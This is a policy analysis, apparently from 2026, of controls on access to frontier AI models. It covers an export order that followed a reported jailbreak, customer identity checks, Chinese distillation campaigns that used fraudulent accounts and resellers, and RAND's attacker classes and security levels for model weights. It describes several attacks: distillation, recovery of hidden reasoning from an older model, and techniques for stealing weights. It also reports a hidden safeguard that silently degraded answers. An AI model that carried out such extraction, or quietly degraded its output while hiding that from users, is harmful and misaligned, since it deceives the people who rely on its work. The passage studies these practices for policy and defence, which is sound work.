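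The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its own tests, every model could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a product to defend, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took its side in an open letter. If the tests are right, the jailbreak would have given Chinese military intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model.

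On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government.

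Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for new models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

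Anthropic could see where a request appeared to come from and who was paying, but neither shows citizenship or residence status. Blocking every internet address outside the United States would have left foreign nationals inside the country with access. A document check might not have been enough either, because an ordinary American driving licence does not prove citizenship. The company would have needed passports or residence permits from each user.

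Checks on companies would also have missed some of the people the order excluded. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes Legion, a customer in San Jose that builds software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. A KYC check would have found an American company with an ordinary business, even though the order excluded some of its staff.

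Anthropic had only one evening to find a solution, so the case does not prove that nationality checks are impossible. With several months' notice, a provider could collect passports or require business customers to certify the status of their users. Employers that handle controlled technical data already run similar checks on their own staff. The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. The final withdrawal followed a better classifier and promises of cooperation, and the terms that Anthropic and Lutnick announced included no new identity checks on customers.

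Nationality is also a poor indicator of risk. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or set up a company in Delaware, and very few foreign users of a popular model work for such a service.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Before June 2026, a provider of online computing had good reason to think that it did not need to ask customers their nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had advised this in an opinion that also placed computing services outside the export rules. It made an exception for providers who know that the service will directly assist certain weapons work. In 2011 the bureau added that a cloud company does not need export licences for its foreign IT administrators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains.

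A third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned software that customers use on a remote server without downloading it, which is close to how people use an AI model. The Bureau reasoned that no software is exported, because the foreign user sends in data and receives processed data back. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context", so what the server sends back might itself be controlled.

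Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the June order. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. BIS has often sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the diversion finding some factual basis, but says that using a country-specific regulation to cover every foreigner worldwide is unprecedented.

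Two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether it had tested rival models against the same standard.

Both grounds require an export, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might mean by "export". The model weights are the clearest case, since they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

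The model's answers might also count as technology, which export law defines as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This argument fits the stated concern best, and the 2014 opinion does not rule it out. But it would justify controls only on particular kinds of answer, whereas Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

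Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the broadest claim, that access alone is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

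According to the essay, the government would probably reply that distillation lets a user extract the model's abilities, so access amounts to release. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. This analogy would not bind a court. Distillation also requires a very large number of answers, so the risk might justify limiting volume or checking heavy users more closely, but it is a weak reason to bar a Canadian programmer from asking a single question.

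The order was withdrawn, and no court has settled whether the department's broad reading of its powers is correct. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The November rule on data centres did not test the department's reading, because it applies to shipments of chips.

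Congress could give BIS clearer authority. The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

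The House bill refers to any foreign person and any item under US export jurisdiction, so it could cover AI models if BIS classed them as controlled items. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a narrower Senate version in December 2025. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* summarises it as covering people and companies from countries of concern who use cloud infrastructure from outside the United States. "Infrastructure" here means rented computing power, so the Senate text would probably cover a Chinese company's use of rented chips but not its use of a chatbot. The House bill reached the Senate on 13 January. On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed both versions as a way to close a "dangerous loophole".

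### Privacy, exclusion and the burden on small customers

Supporters of identity checks mainly expect them to make it harder for banned users to return, since each new account would require a new identity and not just a new email address. They also expect the checks to give investigators a name to start from when they find abuse. Both gains are plausible against companies and individual criminals, but they are smaller against a state, which can issue passports for false identities.

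Identity checks reduce privacy for everyone who goes through them. A provider that verifies identity can link a person's legal name to what they have asked the model about, which may include an illness or a dispute with an employer. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company acknowledged that this policy has "real costs for us with customers".

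A provider can reduce the intrusion by having a separate firm examine the documents and report only whether the customer passed. But the documents still exist somewhere, and a foreign intelligence service would value a list of the people who use advanced models for security research. It is safer not to collect documents from customers whose use poses little risk.

Nationality rules also exclude lawful users abroad, some of whom help to make models safer. The June order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the two models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a warning from Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, that such orders would drive Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories back to China. Nobody has shown that this happened during the 18 days. But researchers who left would take their algorithmic insights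 with them, so driving them out could give away more than the rule protected.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* partly defends the order, suggesting that it covered all foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. On that view, the harm came from the choice of tool, and a rule aimed at companies controlled from a few countries would spare most foreign users. It would still restrict some harmless ones, such as a Chinese-owned game studio in Canada.

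Small customers have the most trouble with complicated rules. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every direct and indirect connection to a restricted model, work out which foreign employees and contractors can use it, and record when they cut off access. A bank has a compliance department for this work, but a ten-person software firm may have to take an engineer off its product. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". As a litigant, it had reason to exaggerate, but it did lose a model that its platform relied on.

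AI developers could adapt the tiered checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud computing. Providers charge by the token, so they already know which customers are the heaviest users. The threshold for full checks is harder to set. If it were 100 million tokens a month, a distiller could collect the 4 billion tokens needed to distil DeepSeek-R1 in a month with about 40 accounts just under the limit. Lowering it to 10 million would force the distiller to run about 400 accounts, but would also subject many more legitimate small firms to full checks.

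Full KYC is worthwhile for models with dangerous abilities, because a provider can choose a limited number of organisations and check each one properly. For ordinary access, a provider can reasonably begin with light checks and ask for more identification if an account's behaviour is suspicious.

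## Distillation campaigns as a test of customer checks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Chinese companies have distilled Claude and OpenAI's models anyway. These campaigns are the best public test of access controls because the companies that got past the checks are well known and the providers have counted many of their requests.

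### What providers and reporters found

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using other software, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would get past Chinese censorship.

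The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach that number, so such an account would not stand out by its volume.

OpenAI took its complaint to Congress the same month, accusing DeepSeek in a memo of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity to China and a little to Russia, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin Global (2026). Lawfare noted that Google had reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models.

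Anthropic said in February that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the kinds of account that distillers exploited most. In June it told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba's total is about nine times the February total for the other three companies. Anthropic also tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026), though this count may include the earlier 3.4 million. Better detection could explain some of the growth since February, but the tighter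 verification did not stop large campaigns.

These figures come from companies that compete with the accused and want the government's help against them, and outsiders cannot check the number of exchanges. Chinese researchers' own publications provide more independent evidence. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, having another OpenAI model translate them, and building 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had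 used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

Reuters had earlier examined more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers were training defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

A project like the one in Shanghai is far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic described. One account could collect 5,000 answers in a few days, and a provider looking for huge volumes would not notice. A military laboratory with a single narrow application may not need more answers than that.

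### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, took up the companies' accusations and widened them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They listed the American models that each company had used, so readers can compare their account with those models' release dates.

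| Chinese model | What the agencies allege | Relevant dates | Do the dates fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Training on twelve American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 | V3: December 2024. R1: January 2025. GPT-5: August 2025. Sonnet 4.5: September 2025 | Not for the original V3 and R1, and only partly for later versions |
| MiniMax M2 | Training on Gemini 3 Pro and others in late 2025 | M2: October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro: November 2025 | Only if the agencies mean the updated M2.1 of December |
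| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Training on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5: on sale 9 to 12 June 2026 and again from 1 July. K3: July 2026 | Yes, but only for a late stage of training |
| Z.AI (no model named) | Distilling billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5: April 2026 | Yes |

The DeepSeek entry has the most serious problem. Of the twelve models on its list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" (OpenAI sold no model under exactly that name) existed when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. DeepSeek later published other versions, including R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August 2025, both of which the US standards institute NIST evaluated. Those versions could have used Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, well after the agencies' "mid-2025" cut-off.

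Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone can download and run the model without an account. Distilling an open model under a permissive licence is "authorized" by the definition in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI and Anthropic belong. The model's presence on the list suggests that the agencies recorded every American model they saw Moonshot use, whether or not the use broke any terms.

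None of this clears the companies. The dates for Z.AI fit, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some support to the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5. It mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, though its summary doesn't name the company. But the lists are best read as a rough guide to what each company used, not a record of which outputs went into which model.

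The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale means little without a comparison. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total about 1% of that.

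The share of tokens is a crude measure, though, since a small amount of good reasoning data late in training can improve a model greatly. A better benchmark is the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would reach that total at about 300 tokens each, so its campaign was easily large enough to matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would need to average about 27,000 tokens. Unless DeepSeek took far more through accounts that Anthropic missed, Claude is unlikely to have been central to anything it built. DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI, which has published no comparable count.

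Timing also limits what distillation can explain. Moonshot had at most about five weeks of public access to Fable 5 before it released K3. That is long enough to collect outputs and train a nearly finished model on them, but developing a large model takes months. Z.AI's case is similar. GPT-5.5 was two months old in late June, and by then the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Z.AI's GLM-5.2 alongside it at about a fifth of the cost, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

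To show that distillation is the core, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs, or obtain a company's training data. The agencies published neither kind of evidence, though they may have secret intelligence that supports the claim. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

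The agencies also called DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. They are right that the figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek's technical report had itself excluded earlier research and experiments from it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no independent estimate of the true cost.

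Some of the advisory repeats what the industry had already disclosed. The agencies describe MiniMax redirecting its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and reseller networks with tens of thousands of accounts. Both details match what Anthropic reported in February, so they should not count as separate findings by Anthropic and the agencies.

The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in what they published. The government has almost certainly been aware since at least July 2026, when US Commerce Department officials raised the practice with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu, according to Reuters. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

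### The dispute over the word "theft"

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. In April, the embassy called similar White House claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese officials in Chengdu defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

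The companies that complain of theft have a weak legal position. An intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen to lobby the government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission. Those lawsuits make it awkward for an AI company to complain about distillation, though they don't make distillation lawful.

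Part of the American industry also objects to the word. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse a normal method of developing models with the unauthorised taking of data, and to deal with the latter through narrow legal and commercial rules. Several signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that distil, and Meta said it had used distillation throughout the training of Muse Glimmer, an open model it released in August.

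Training a model on another provider's outputs in breach of contract is a dispute over terms, and the provider still has everything it had before. But opening accounts under false identities is fraud, whatever the customer does with the answers. A claim of stolen trade secrets is more plausible for text that the provider tries to hide, such as a model's full reasoning, than for answers it sells to any paying customer. A government could therefore punish the use of false identities, or the extraction of hidden reasoning, without deciding that all unauthorised distillation is theft.

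The White House has so far relied on pressure and coordination. In a memo of 23 April 2026, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he promised to share information with American companies, help them work together and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum told agencies to partner with AI companies against malicious distillation.

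Lawfare doubted that the April plan would frighten Chinese labs. The House bill on documenting state support would at least address the weakest part of the public evidence.

### Why identity checks failed and what providers added

A provider's identity check covers whoever opens an account, but the Chinese developers often bought access through intermediaries. The agencies describe purchases through resellers, cloud companies that offer American models, and aggregators, which combine many models in one service and strip out details about the user. In each case the provider has to rely on the intermediary to check the real users, and grey-market resellers make their money by not checking.

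Closing accounts achieves little against such a market. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Developers also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them within their teams. A subscription costs a flat monthly fee, so a team that uses one all day pays much less per answer than an API customer. A sign-up check may not flag such an account, but the provider can compare the account's usage with its fee.

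Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Some of those conversations included sensitive information. Such traffic is unusually hard for the provider to recognise as distillation because it consists of real people asking ordinary questions.

This pushed providers to monitor what accounts do. Anthropic has built classifiers that look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill, or requests for step-by-step reasoning. Any one of these prompts may look harmless, so Anthropic also links accounts that act together. Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing exposed DeepSeek's accounts. The agencies also advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for supposedly individual accounts that send as many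 requests as a large company.

Identity still matters here because it can help the provider link accounts. If twenty accounts share a payment card or an owner, the provider can close all of them after catching one. A false identity that the distiller uses only once doesn't provide such a link.

A provider that suspects distillation can leave the account open and make the answers less useful for training, for instance by shortening the reasoning or varying the style. The agencies recommend doing this "subtly", without telling the suspect, since a distiller who learns of it will switch to another route. They also recommend that providers inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. The secrecy may not last, because some distillers already test the quality of answers to spot such defences.

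Anthropic had tried this three months earlier and abandoned it. Fable 5, launched in June 2026, had a hidden safeguard that degraded answers to suspected distillers. Researchers and competitors objected that it could corrupt honest evaluations, and on 11 June the company apologised, according to Goargula AI News (2026). It would instead send suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and show users when it did so. Anthropic explained that it had been able to build the hidden version quickly and target it narrowly, but accepted that it had made the wrong choice.

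The main drawback of silent degradation is the harm to customers flagged by mistake. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, a detector that catches 99% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about ten innocent customers for every distiller. With a visible fallback, those customers can complain or ask for a review, but under the agencies' scheme they would get worse answers without being told. Customer checks could reduce the harm if providers exempted heavy users they had already investigated.

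Providers can also withhold a model's reasoning, the most valuable text for a distiller. They commonly show users a summary of it or return it in encrypted form. But researchers showed in a paper called "Stolen Thoughts" that they could recover hidden reasoning by exploiting an older, less protected model, The Stack reported. Their findings suggested that Moonshot might have obtained reasoning this way, and also implicated Z.AI's GLM-5.2. In September OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Withholding reasoning deprives honest customers of a way to check how the model reached its answer.

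No single provider sees all of a campaign that spreads its requests over several companies. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and the agencies want this to become routine. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who would organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have. Antitrust law may also hinder sharing, as Egan and Heim feared it would for cloud providers.

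### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

In late November Reuters reported the first signs that these defences were working. According to Constantin's summary, Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with the company said that the safeguards had slowed its work, but Moonshot could still distil good American models. If it is distilling a Meta model whose weights have been published, it can run that model on its own computers without passing any customer check.

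Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next large model. One of two people who described the delay to Reuters blamed it partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says can match the performance of models about three times its size or more. If so, the delay has set Z.AI back less than one would think from the missed date.

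The new American rule on remote computing took effect on 19 November, around the time of the delays. It can explain little of Z.AI's missed date, because the release was planned for that month and data centres that already served Chinese companies had until February to obtain a licence. The rule matters more for GLM-5.5, which Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year. The same person said the restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

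Only the slip from November to the end of the year, a month or two at most, has been even "partly" linked to blocked distillation. Earlier chip shortages or ordinary engineering trouble could account for the rest of the delay. Reuters did not say how long the safeguards had delayed Moonshot.

The estimated effects of losing computing power are larger, but they are forecasts. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. It has not lost all of it, since the rule still allows rentals below the threshold. Moonshot is also looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The forecast is plausible, since KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad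 were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

The two effects are also hard to separate in principle. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can reuse one computation-heavy answer many times. A company that can no longer distil must do more of the work on its own chips, just when the new rule makes chips harder to rent. Blocking distillation may therefore hurt Moonshot more in 2027 than it did in 2026, even if the safeguards get no better.

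Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The November evidence is consistent with his view but thin. It comes from a few anonymous people, and staff at a company that has missed a deadline have a reason to blame Washington.

The next releases should provide a better comparison. Z.AI and Moonshot face the same safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Z.AI has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips, while Moonshot trains on rented computers abroad. If Moonshot's Kimi K4 is delayed much longer than Z.AI's GLM-5.5, lost computing power will be the likelier cause. Similar delays at both companies would point towards the safeguards.

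## Security levels for model weights and research secrets

Customer checks cannot stop an intruder who copies the weights. In 2024 RAND introduced the terms that many companies and officials now use to discuss this threat. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and protection into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number. Later laws and company policies refer to these levels, so it matters how RAND arrived at them.

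### Five classes of attacker

A class describes the effort behind a single operation, whoever runs it, so a low-priority attempt by a skilled hacking group counts as OC2. RAND gives each class a rough upper limit.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Other resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
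| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have less of everything except access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Legal cover and the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

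The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a developer faces an OC5 attacker therefore depends on a foreign government's priorities, which the developer can't observe.

RAND puts disgruntled employees in OC3 alongside criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. Its experts gave OC3 attackers at most a 20% chance of getting their own candidate hired, but gave OC5 attackers more than 80%. A programme designed to catch resentful staff may miss an employee planted by a foreign intelligence service, who has the state's help in appearing loyal.

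### How states could reach the weights

RAND's 38 techniques fall into nine categories. For each technique, experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%) in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives one example from each category, with the scores for the two strongest classes.

| Category | Techniques | Example | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
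| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Cracking passwords | 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a weakness in its encryption | 3 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation | 2 | 3 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 4 |
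| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a service or product the developer uses | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Placing a candidate in a job | 3 | 5 |

OC5 attackers score 4 or 5 on 29 of the 38 techniques, and OC4 attackers do so on 18. Eight techniques that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 become more feasible at OC4. They include picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions and defeating the physical protection of its hardware. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these techniques.

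For these scores, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus any specific defence that the technique is meant to defeat. RAND also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that a state has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model.

Each score covers only one operation, and a state can try again. If an attack has a 20% chance of working, five independent attempts give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts on the same company are rarely independent, since a defender who notices the first will prepare for the second. But most state intruders go unnoticed for years.

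At least one of RAND's estimates now looks too low. RAND gave OC4 attackers a 20–40% chance of succeeding with distillation, and lone hackers even less, but Chinese companies have since collected millions of Claude's answers and trained imitations. RAND did note that the nature of distillation could change very quickly, and it may have been estimating the chance of making a closer copy than those companies did.

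### SL1 to SL3: from basic precautions to organised crime

SL1 consists of precautions that most technology companies already take, such as multifactor authentication, regular software updates and the use of a reputable cloud provider. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because products built in-house are more likely to introduce new flaws than to fix existing ones.

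At SL2 the developer applies good industry practice everywhere. It keeps weights on servers and off employees' laptops, tracks every copy, and logs all sensitive interactions with the weights. Outside specialists test its defences, and it pays people who report flaws. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

SL3 is meant to stop insiders and criminal syndicates. The developer stores the weights centrally, on dedicated devices, and tightly limits who can reach them. Authorised staff work through a software interface that offers only simple forms of access and makes copying difficult. For example, a researcher might be able to test the model and see the result, but have no command for downloading the weights. The code behind the interface should be short and well established. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark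 Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", meaning that every extra function gives the attacker something more to exploit.

The insider programme includes monitoring, training and a rule that several people must approve the most sensitive actions. These measures also help against outsiders, since a hacker using an employee's stolen password appears to be an insider. The developer also checks its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioning, and sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal intruders who access them.

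RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer could not protect the weights without drastically cutting that number, for instance to a few dozen at most. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A well-designed interface eases the conflict, because researchers who can use the model but not copy it pose less risk.

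SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND raises the number to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had a 50% chance of stopping an attacker, two would stop 75% of attempts, four about 94% and eight more than 99%. But independence is hard to achieve, because a bribed administrator may be able to open several layers, and a single flaw in widely used software can weaken several of them.

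### SL4 and SL5: defences against states

At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at its most critical points. It isolates the stored weights, uses specialised hardware for every outside connection, and physically limits how much data can leave. Where the technology allows, it also protects the weights while the model is running. Auditors check the source code of all hardware that employees' devices use, and those devices run only approved software.

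SL4 also has stricter measures for people. The developer occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors and others with influence over the company. Its security team needs experience with foreign intelligence services, the ability to find unknown software flaws, and enough authority to resist managers who want to take shortcuts. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels.

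SL5 protection should match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. The developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network and supervises everyone who enters the facility. It buys critical hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers, or makes its own. It formally verifies key hardware, which means proving mathematically that each component behaves as specified. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if this prolongs the outage.

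Isolating model weights conflicts with a developer's main business of serving customers over the internet. RAND made an exception for models in "production use" and called for research into specialised devices that could serve customers while protecting the weights. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND gave no timetable for individual measures but warned that some SL5 work could take years. Its examples of SL5 measures include rethinking how companies build data centres, aggressively limiting access to weights and adding many redundant defences. RAND thought that protecting weights while a model runs was feasible in the near term, although the technology was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

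*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, said the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. No existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's most determined attack. Nevo proposed that the government first build small pilot sites that only run finished models, then full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

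Some of the help Nevo wants would cost less than a building. American agencies have technology that protects hardware from tampering, but they have not shared some of it because of secrecy. Private employers may also need changes in employment law before they can screen staff thoroughly enough, and Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

### What the levels rest on

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. RAND also held workshops where experts could debate the scores in person. It did not test the levels by building a system to each one and having teams attack it.

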